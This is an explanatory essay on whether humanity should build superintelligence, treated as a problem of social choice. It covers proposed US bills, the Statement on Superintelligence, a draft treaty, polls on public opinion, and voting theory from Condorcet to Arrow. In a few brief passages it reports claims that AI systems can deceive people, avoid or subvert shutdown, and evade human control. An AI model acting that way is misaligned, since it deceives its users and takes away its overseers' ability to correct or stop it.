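# Should humanity build superintelligence? The decision as a problem of social choice

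## What exactly would be decided, and what does it mean to aggregate preferences about it?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, though several leading AI companies have said they aim to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in a 2014 book, and lawyers have since taken it up. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of whether machines could become legal persons, follows Bostrom in describing an intellect that outperforms humans in almost all meaningful fields of activity. Supporters expect superintelligence to bring cures, discoveries and great wealth, while opponents fear that nobody could control it and that humanity could lose its freedom or die out. A single such system could affect everyone on Earth, including people who didn't want it, so a decision to build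 one is in effect a decision for everybody. Social choice theory, a field on the border of economics, political science and philosophy, studies how a group can turn its members' differing views into one decision.

### The options

Most people who argue about superintelligence defend one of four courses: build it as fast as possible, build it under rules, build it only once certain conditions hold, or never build it. Some proposals do not fit neatly into one of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the plans that compete with it: government licensing, early access for defenders, a joint global project, and racing ahead while slowing one's opponents. Racing fits the first course and licensing the second, but a joint project could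 be a way of building carefully or of not building for a long time, depending on its charter. The treaty proposes a halt that might last decades but would end once researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, meaning how to give such a system goals compatible with human interests.

The options "once conditions hold" and "never" can also be hard to distinguish. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a post for readers who already think the race toward superintelligence is bad, points out that a pause could be indefinite and a ban temporary.

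### What counts as superintelligence

All four courses refer to superintelligence, which legislators have defined in very different ways. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system would be illegal if it met either of two tests. The first covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

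Matching humans across a broad range of tasks is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding them at almost everything. A system as good as a competent professional at law, programming, medicine and mathematics might well qualify, whatever its failings elsewhere. Arguably, some systems on sale in late 2026 already do. If so, the bill would partly concern dismantling existing systems, and the summary does assign a new federal agency to supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence. A press release issued the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a different bar. It describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that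 the sponsors had not yet released the full text, so the wording a court would apply was still open.

The difference matters because the bill combines two of the four courses. It would ban superintelligence permanently, and it would pause other advanced AI development only until a regulator had rules in place. A lower bar therefore moves systems out of the pause and into the permanent ban.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had joined their tests with "and" instead of "or" a year earlier. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a superintelligence must operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. A brilliant system that could not alter itself would fall outside. (That bill would set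 up a federal testing programme and leave the question of a ban for later.)

Scher and colleagues have the narrowest definition, an AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such an AI, so their treaty limits computation. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. The prohibition is therefore much wider than the definition, and a voter who agreed to "no machine that could destroy humanity" might be surprised to learn that she had also ruled out training models like DeepSeek-R1.

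### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known case for waiting is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right. However, the Statement and the institute's press release describe superintelligence differently. The Statement's preamble refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the press release, by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and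 Artists Call for a Prohibition*, has "most".

The prohibition ends only when both conditions hold, so neither scientists nor the public could lift it alone. The Statement gives no test for either condition. Measuring public buy-in, in particular, requires deciding whose views count, what question to ask, and how strong the support must be. The institute's own practice shows how easy it is to skip these decisions. Alongside the Statement, it released a US poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, then said that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute had, though the United States has about 4% of the world's population.

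Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected to the Statement on other grounds in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira with the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Ball argued that a ban would need a statutory definition, and that any workable one would cover systems people want. His example was an AI that has largely solved mathematics, reasons about law and writes code better than anyone, and speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it inherently dangerous. He also argued that nobody can establish whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a prohibition, he said, only a specially sanctioned group could do that work, which would create a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental one, with dangers of its own.

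The statement's conditional form bothered Ball. In the online exchange that thezvi collected in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he wrote that he would have stayed silent had the signatories simply declared that humanity should never build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had taken the "until" clause for a concession to people like Ball. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that declaring values before having a plan can be useful, because it lets people who care discover how many others do. Tegmark replied that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

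In the debate, Tegmark went further and argued that the law need not define superintelligence at all. Legislators could list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons, and require a company to satisfy independent experts that its system will not cause them, much as drug makers must. Ball thought a regulator with such a broad remit would end up serving industries that want protection from competition. Tegmark's proposal does meet the objection about definitions, but it drops the Statement's condition of public buy-in. It is a licensing scheme that allows building under rules, and experts weigh the benefits and harms without consulting the public.

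### The parts of a social choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* starts from a set of individuals and a set of options. Each individual supplies an input, such as a vote or a ranking, and the full list of inputs is called a profile. A social choice rule assigns one collective decision to every possible profile. Examples include majority rule and dictatorship, under which the decision always matches one fixed person's vote.

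Many other voting rules are possible. Three people voting yes or no can produce eight combinations of votes. If each combination can lead to yes, no or a tie, there are 3^8, or 6,561, possible rules for this group. Most are absurd, but "let the people decide" does not specify which one to use.

Some rules also have a default, the outcome that stands if no option gains enough support. A criminal jury's default is acquittal. The Statement's default is that nobody builds superintelligence. Under another Sanders proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), construction of AI data centres would stop until Congress had enacted a list of protections and expressly ended the moratorium, so the halt would continue if Congress deadlocked. Without such a law, construction can continue during a deadlock.

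Inputs differ in how much information they contain about people's preferences. A ranking might put "build under rules" above "never", and "never" above "build as fast as possible". It does not show whether the person would barely notice the difference between these options or would give up everything to avoid the last.

### Three choices before any vote

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute identifies three issues that someone must settle before any social choice procedure can run: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum was writing about AI systems that take their ethics from society's views, but he notes that the same issues arise in every social choice. The procedure cannot settle them itself, because someone must first decide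 who gets to vote on who can vote. For example, American women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

The outcome can depend on who has standing. In a hypothetical village of nine adults and three children, five adults favour building superintelligence, while the other four adults and all three children want to wait. A majority vote among the adults favours building, 5 to 4, but including the children changes the result to waiting, 7 to 5.

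The all-affected principle in political theory holds that everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Baum presents this idea as the procedural argument for social choice and illustrates it with the American slogan "no taxation without representation." Applied to superintelligence, the principle seems to give all of humanity a say. That counts against any one country deciding alone. Sanders, while proposing an American statute, said that people throughout the world must determine the future. The principle also counts against the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, because its governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. They defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power lies, rather than who is affected.

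Children are the easiest of the hard cases to include. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and children are usually left out because they are thought to lack the capacity for reasoned judgement. Baum thinks excluding them may do little harm where parents vote with their children in mind, though he considers it arguably unfair in itself. People not yet born have no such parents to vote for them. Animals can't be polled, but they have interests that a superintelligence could serve or harm. Baum gives the example of livestock. Robots that learned their values only from humans could continue or worsen the cruelty of factory farms, while robots that also took account of the animals might reduce it.

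Digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences or interests of their own, are an even stranger case. Baum cites the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, who would grant legal standing to an AI with complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits, and contrasts him with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody should build machines that merit standing. AI systems can also be copied. If every copy had a vote, whoever ran the most copies could outvote humanity, but denying copies the vote merely because they are numerous looks to Baum like apartheid South Africa's treatment of its black majority. The all-affected principle fails here because many of these minds would exist only if humanity decided to build superintelligence, so who is affected depends on the decision itself.

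The way preferences are measured can change the village's answer just as easily. Suppose all nine adults pay for an AI service. An economist who infers preferences from purchases might record nine votes for more powerful AI where the survey found five. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving and her answers to a questionnaire suggest opposite preferences, and either could be taken as her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The yearly discount rates range from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing. Much of that spread seems to come from how the studies asked the question. Beings who cannot answer at all need a proxy to vote for them, and someone has to choose that proxy.

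The result of aggregating preferences can depend on whether their strength counts. If the five adults in the survey want superintelligence mildly and the four dread it, counting heads still favours building, but adding up the strength of their preferences favours waiting. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Baum quotes, would let a strong preference of 10% of humanity counter a muddled one of 60%. But this requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, thought such comparisons had no meaning. Amartya Sen replied that judgements of social welfare may be impossible to make well without them. The comparisons are hardest where people hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything. If one villager holds that no one may ever gamble with human survival, and another that no one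 may ever forbid research, both preferences are infinitely strong when taken literally.

### Right, or merely legitimate?

Once the village has settled all this and reached a result, it is hard to sustain the claim that the result is right because the group favours it. Baum's paper is largely an attack on that claim. If "right" meant "what the aggregate favours", building would be right when the village counted only adults, one vote each, and wrong when it included children or weighted preferences by strength, with no change in anybody's opinion.

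The more modest claim is that a fair procedure makes a decision legitimate, so that even the losers have reason to accept it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) surveys several versions. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. Neither view requires the outcome to be correct. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) also argues that an AI system's decision can be technically correct and still lack legitimacy because it lacked due process. The same reasoning seems to apply to a company that built superintelligence on its own judgement, even if that judgement turned out to be right.

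A majority decision can be legitimate and still be fatally wrong. Defenders of majority rule often appeal to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has a true answer, that voters judge independently, and that each is right with the same probability, somewhat above one half. The majority is then more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters makes it less reliable.

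Nobody has a track record on superintelligence that would show whether members of the public are more likely to be right than wrong about it. Condorcet's argument also requires a question with a correct answer. Whether a given system would stay under control has one, but how much risk is worth running for a cure for cancer may not, and if it doesn't, the crowd cannot be accurate or inaccurate about it. Baum similarly argues that anyone who defends voting because crowds reach better results needs a standard of "better" that does not itself come from the crowd.

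The Statement's two conditions roughly follow this division, leaving scientists to judge safety and the public to decide on acceptance. This is sensible up to a point, but scientific consensus is also an aggregate, and Condorcet's assumptions apply to experts too. If most of them learned the subject from the same papers and rely on the same few tests, a thousand experts who agree may provide far fewer than a thousand independent judgements.

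## What do people say when they are asked?

The Statement on Superintelligence would forbid building superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement, released a survey alongside it that tried to measure how much buy-in already exists. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises that survey. The institute knew of no earlier large public survey of American attitudes to such systems. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through an online panel. The firm weighted the answers to match the adult population and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

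### Inside the 64%

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports how respondents thought companies should proceed with "Superhuman AI". The survey described this as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is in effect superintelligence. Thirty percent said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Only 16% wanted development to continue, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the firm classed another 16% as ambiguous.

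The 64% that the institute publicised is the sum of "never" and "only once safe". It is a fair measure of opposition to building superintelligence now, but a much weaker measure of opposition to ever building it. If researchers proved superintelligence safe and everyone in the "only once safe" group accepted the proof, half the sample would favour building it and 30% would still oppose it. Answers also varied with how powerful the AI would be. For "Expert-level AI", which would only match skilled professionals, 17% said "never" and 40% wanted a halt until it was safe.

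Many people saw good reasons to build superhuman AI even though they opposed building it now. Of the whole sample, 67% called solving the major scientific challenges a good reason to build it, 66% said the same of abundance, and 58% of ending disease, ageing and death. 66% also called possible human extinction a good reason not to build it. These answers are consistent, because someone can think a cure for cancer is an excellent reason to build and extinction a better reason to wait.

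But another 23% said possible extinction was a *bad* reason not to build superintelligence. Some of them presumably think extinction is too unlikely to matter. However, the answers ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", so a hurried respondent could easily have chosen "very bad" to mean that extinction would be very bad.

The answers on policy also suggest that some people answered carelessly, approving of whatever policy the pollster described. According to the Future of Life Institute, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until developers prove safety, so at least 37% supported both. Those answers are consistent if someone wants a pause first and slow progress afterwards. The answers from respondents who work in AI and machine learning are harder to reconcile. In that group, 52% supported unrestricted development,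 yet heavy regulation was the most popular approach, so at least a few people supported both.

### Knowledge and occupation

Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about AI. It asked when AI would be able to do various things, some of which it could do already, and scored the answers out of 16. The share who opposed building superhuman AI now rose from 49% of low scorers to 64% of moderate scorers and 72% of high scorers. Support for carrying on fell from 23% to 15% and then 13%.

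This gap is weak evidence that people turn against superintelligence as they learn about it, for three reasons. First, the test favours cautious people, because respondents lost marks for not knowing that current systems can deceive people and act to avoid shutdown. Second, high scorers were older, richer and better educated than low scorers, and any of these differences might explain part of the gap. Third, low scorers seem more indifferent to AI than enthusiastic about it, since they were less moved by nearly everything. Only 48% of them called possible extinction a good reason not to build, compared with 79% of high scorers, but they were also less impressed by the prospect of abundance (54% compared with 71%).

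People who *said* they knew a lot about AI were less cautious. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of technology workers and 39% of people who scored low on the knowledge test. So whether informed people are more cautious depends on whether a pollster tests their knowledge or asks them to rate it themselves. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on an August 2026 survey, also reports that people's actual knowledge of AI differs from their own estimate of it.

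### Who should decide

The survey also asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national regulatory agencies a very close second, followed by independent scientific organisations and then the technology companies building it. Low scorers put the companies first. Americans were thus willing to give a large say to bodies they do not elect and that no single government controls.

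Other pollsters have obtained a more populist answer by offering different options for who should decide. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation led by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would choose billionaires over themselves, and neither poll shows whether Americans would prefer a referendum to a panel of scientists, because neither compared the two directly.

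### The polls of 2026

By autumn 2026 AI was a much bigger political subject, and the large independent pollsters were asking about it, mostly about its pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of US adults thought so and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The majority included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The poll has one of the better samples, with 2,140 adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. About eight in ten adults also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation, according to the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

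A person can think AI is moving too fast because of job losses alone, without having any view on superintelligence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to the subject. It found that 73% of the adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. People who fear misuse might want strict control over who builds superintelligence without wanting to stop everyone from building it.

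When Quinnipiac then offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, similarly reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Four other polls in 2026 asked about superintelligence by name.

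In February the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters, recruited from web panels, about the Statement's demand. Its *AI Principles* (2026) keeps both of the Statement's conditions but replaces "strong public buy-in" with "strong public support".

In September, Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked over 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority support among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). Respondents had to accept or reject the bill's temporary pause and permanent ban together, so they could not express support for the pause alone.

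At the end of the same month, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over such AI.

Blue Rose Research surveyed just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies present as success. The blogger Teslo (2026) published the results in late November in *Building an unpopular world*.

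Opposition to AI development in these polls ranges from under a third to over two-thirds:

| What respondents supported | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Never developing superhuman AI | 30% | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 |
| Stopping powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Having no superintelligent AI agents at all | 45% | Blue Rose, reported by Teslo, November 2026 |
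| Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% | Blue Rose, reported by Teslo, November 2026 |
| Opposing companies that build superintelligent AI | 58% | Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos, September 2026 |
| Never developing superhuman AI, or only once it is safe | 64% | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 |
| Pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% | Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams, September 2026 |
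| Prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | 69% | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 |

The wording of the questions explains more of the spread than changes in opinion do. American opinion may have hardened between 2025 and 2026, but that can't explain most of the spread, because the two highest figures come seven months apart and Quinnipiac's 30% comes from the same month as the 68% for the Sanders-Casar bill. That bill includes a permanent ban, and respondents could only support or oppose it. Quinnipiac offered "never" alongside "only once it is safe", and 30% chose "never". Many supporters of the bill would probably have picked the milder option if it had been offered, much as likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* preferred mandatory safeguards to a ban but a ban to no regulation.

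### How much the questions shape the answers

Fox News prints a warning with its polls that question wording and order can influence results. The institute's February questionnaire shows how this could happen. Before the question on superintelligence, respondents chose between two statements about AI six times. The first pair set human control and a dependable off-switch against the view that mandatory oversight slows progress, and 77% chose control. The next four pairs concerned concentrated power, human relationships, personal freedom and liability, and a large majority favored limits on AI each time. The sixth pair summed up the debate, and 80% chose keeping humans in charge. People who have just favored limits six times may feel committed to them. The principles that followed also all favored limits, so anyone inclined to agree with whatever they read would have supported the prohibition.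 The questionnaire did not define superintelligence before asking about it.

Even so, respondents distinguished between the principles. Between 62% and 69% strongly agreed with the four neighbouring principles, such as requiring a shutdown mechanism, but only 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence. Twenty-four percent were not sure about prohibition, more than for any of the other four, and only 9% disagreed. There is probably a real majority for waiting, though its support is weaker than the 69% figure suggests.

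The 2025 survey did define its terms, at some length. Respondents read that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description also mentioned scientific discoveries, and noted that proponents promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. It was reasonably balanced, but most people have never thought about superintelligence in such detail, so the survey records what Americans say just after reading a short briefing. A different but equally accurate briefing might have produced a different figure.

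Campaigners paid for some of these polls, which is a reason for care, but their involvement does not seem to have created the concern. In the poll for Bores's organisation, half of voters said AI was moving too fast, fewer than the 64% in the AP-NORC poll, which no campaign commissioned. However, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac asked about AI in general. The figures on prohibiting superintelligence come from an organisation that campaigns for a prohibition, and the figures on the Sanders-Casar bill reached the public through a progressive news site. An independent pollster could help a great deal by repeating the institute's 2025 question word for word.

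People who oppose superintelligence may not care much about the issue. In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. A majority can oppose superintelligence and still fail to stop it if its members vote on other issues, such as the cost of living. Strength of feeling makes no difference under a rule that counts everyone equally, but a rule that gives more weight to stronger preferences would discount the majority's opposition, unless its members cared more about superintelligence than about AI in general.

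### Do the answers last?

The public's general mood about AI has been steady since 2023, which suggests that people's answers are not mostly noise or a reaction to headlines. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The "more concerned" share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and was 52% in June 2026, even though AI went from writing passable essays to doing a day's work for a programmer over those three years.

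Party opinion is less settled. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, according to Rutgers, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while overall confidence had barely changed. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation, but such a large swing in under two years suggests that party leaders could also move opinion on superintelligence if they took clear and opposing sides.

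Some individuals are also ambivalent. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast and 2% too slowly. Yet 44% were optimistic about its future development and 41% pessimistic. Some of the optimists must have thought AI was moving too fast, since at most 43% of the sample did not.

The November results from Blue Rose cast doubt on the idea that the public would accept superintelligence once it was safe. Of the respondents, 59% found living in a world run by superintelligent AI unacceptable, and 65% opposed a world without work, while only 20% welcomed it. Teslo argues that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", so averting extinction would not be enough to win them over. This is plausible, and some of the 34% who said in 2025 that they wanted to wait for safety might raise new objections once superintelligence was safe.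 But "a world run by superintelligent AI" describes only one use of the technology. A person could refuse to be governed by AI and still want it to look for cures, and the Blue Rose results do not show how many people would accept it on those terms.

### The rest of humanity

All of these pollsters interviewed American adults. A sample of 2,000 people can represent only the population it came from, and American adults are about 3% of humanity. If everyone on Earth had one vote, the 64% of American adults who opposed building superhuman AI now would account for about 2% of the total. The other 97% of humanity, which includes American children, could reinforce or overturn that result, and polling more American adults would not show which.

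People in other countries may well answer differently from Americans. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so Americans, unlike most other people, can hope for a large share of the profits and can regulate the companies through their own legislature. In the 2025 survey, 59% of Americans called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. People in those countries could see an American lead as a reason to oppose developing it, or to want their own government to develop it first. Someone in a country with few doctors might be more willing than an American to take a risk for better medicine, or might expect to bear the risk without ever getting the medicine.

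## Does the answer depend on which options are offered?

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between three approaches to regulating advanced AI, two at a time (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "no regulation", only users would be held responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop the models from evading human control. A "ban" would outlaw systems more powerful than existing ones "for the time being", until research proved them safe.

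Mandatory standards (the guardrails option) beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and the ban by 66% to 21%. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. Mandatory standards are therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. They also win both contests among Democrats, among Republicans and among independents.

A referendum that offered only the two extremes would produce a ban, though the same voters prefer standards to a ban by three to one. The institute interprets support for a ban more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. Answers to its questions about local data centres fit that interpretation. 57% chose to ban data centres when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative came with guardrails.

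Standards would probably have won a ballot with all three options. At least 44% of respondents must have chosen standards over both the ban and no regulation, while only 21% chose the ban over standards and 8% chose no regulation over standards.

However, the wording favoured standards. It presupposed that companies can stop an AI from evading human control, which many opponents of superintelligence doubt. The ban was also temporary, so respondents could not choose a permanent one. And the question concerned any AI more powerful than today's, which covers much more than superintelligence. When the institute asked about AI "smarter than humans", 82% agreed that companies should not build it until they can demonstrate control. At least 48% of the sample both agreed with that and preferred standards to a ban. The two answers are consistent if those people expected the standards to require such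 a demonstration.

### A referendum without a "yes"

In 1980 Swedes voted on nuclear power, and the ballot gave them no way to vote for keeping it permanently. Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), the official report of the results, reproduces the three options. Options 1 and 2 had the same main text, which said that Sweden would phase out nuclear power as fast as its need for electricity allowed and would meanwhile use up to twelve reactors. Option 2 added demands on the back of the voting slip, such as public ownership of nuclear power stations. Option 3 would close the six reactors then in service within ten years. Options 1, 2 and 3 received 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% of the vote.

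Parliament then decided to use all twelve reactors and phase them out by 2010, but abolished that deadline in 1997, according to *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history by the Swedish power company Vattenfall. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980) instead reported that voters had accepted an *expansion* of nuclear power, from six reactors to as many as twelve, by 58% to 39%. Both accounts of the vote are accurate, since under options 1 and 2 Sweden would first add reactors and eventually close them all.

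Option 2 finished 22,433 votes ahead of option 3. If 22,434 of option 2's supporters had chosen option 1 instead, option 3, the fastest phase-out, would have come first, although 58% of voters would still have chosen a slower one. A ballot on superintelligence that offered two versions of "build under rules" and one of "never" could similarly split a majority that favors building under rules.

### Now, later or never

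Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three equal blocs of voters must choose between building superintelligence now, building it later once certain conditions are met, and never building it.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Now | Later | Never |
| Cautious voters | Later | Never | Now |
| All-or-nothing voters | Never | Now | Later |

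The enthusiasts and the all-or-nothing voters prefer "now" to "later". The enthusiasts and the cautious prefer "later" to "never". But the cautious and the all-or-nothing voters prefer "never" to "now". Every option loses to another by two to one, so the majority has no coherent ranking even though each bloc does. This pattern is known as a Condorcet cycle.

Whoever controls the order of voting then controls the result, because the option introduced last wins. A chair who wants "never" can hold a vote between "now" and "later", which "now" wins, and then put "now" against "never". A chair who wants "later" starts with "never" against "now", and a chair who wants "now" starts with "later" against "never".

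With these three rankings, a cycle arises whenever every bloc has less than half the votes, even if the blocs differ in size. If the enthusiasts and the cautious have 45% each and the all-or-nothing voters only 10%, "now" beats "later" by 55 to 45, "later" beats "never" by 90 to 10, and "never" beats "now" by 55 to 45.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than a series of majority votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions that he thought a rule should meet, in their modern form:

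- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group (the Pareto principle).
- The rule is not a dictatorship.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).

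Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. With only two, such as "build" and "don't build", majority rule meets them all, so the difficulty begins when people can also choose "not yet".

Critics have often attacked the last condition, which rules out some well-known voting methods, including the Borda count. Under the Borda count, a voter choosing among three options gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last. Suppose that three people rank "now" first, "later" second and "never" third, while two people rank "later" first, "now" second and "never" third. "Now" wins by 8 points to 7. If the two people move "never" above "now", "later" wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their ranking of "now" against "later".

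One defence of the Borda count is that the new ranking is relevant information. Someone who prefers never building superintelligence to building it now may fear building it now more than someone who ranks "never" last. But the two voters may be lying to help their favourite. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that every rule that can select any of three or more options, and is not a dictatorship, sometimes lets a voter get a better result by voting insincerely.

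The political scientist William Riker, and others after him, took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. That seems too strong, because the theorem assumes that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, and people's actual rankings may be much less varied.

### Options on a line

The four courses fall naturally on a line from least to most strict: build as fast as possible, build under rules, build once conditions hold, never build. A voter has single-peaked preferences if she likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences on the same line, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites.

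Suppose that among 101 such voters, 20 want to build fast, 35 want to build under rules, 30 want to build once conditions hold, and 16 want never to build. The median voter is the 51st, who wants to build under rules. That option beats building fast by 81 to 20 and "once conditions hold" by 55 to 46. If the group adopted the median of everyone's stated favourites, voters would gain nothing by misstating theirs. For example, a voter who wants to wait until conditions hold is already on the strict side of the median, so pretending to want "never" wouldn't move it.

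The all-or-nothing voters break Black's condition because they rank the middle option last. Reordering the options doesn't help, because the rankings in a three-way cycle are not single-peaked on any ordering (Morreau 2014, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). Whichever option is in the middle, some bloc ranks it last.

A reasonable person could hold the view "now or never, but not half-measures". She might think that humanity is better off without superintelligence, but that if someone must build it, several rival companies should do so now, because waiting could leave it to a single authorised project with a monopoly. Dean Ball saw this danger in a conditional prohibition.

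It is not known how many people prefer both "now" and "never" to "later". The AI Policy Institute's survey could not detect them because it left out "never". Among the three options it did offer, at most 8% of respondents can have ranked the middle one last, since only 8% chose no regulation over standards.

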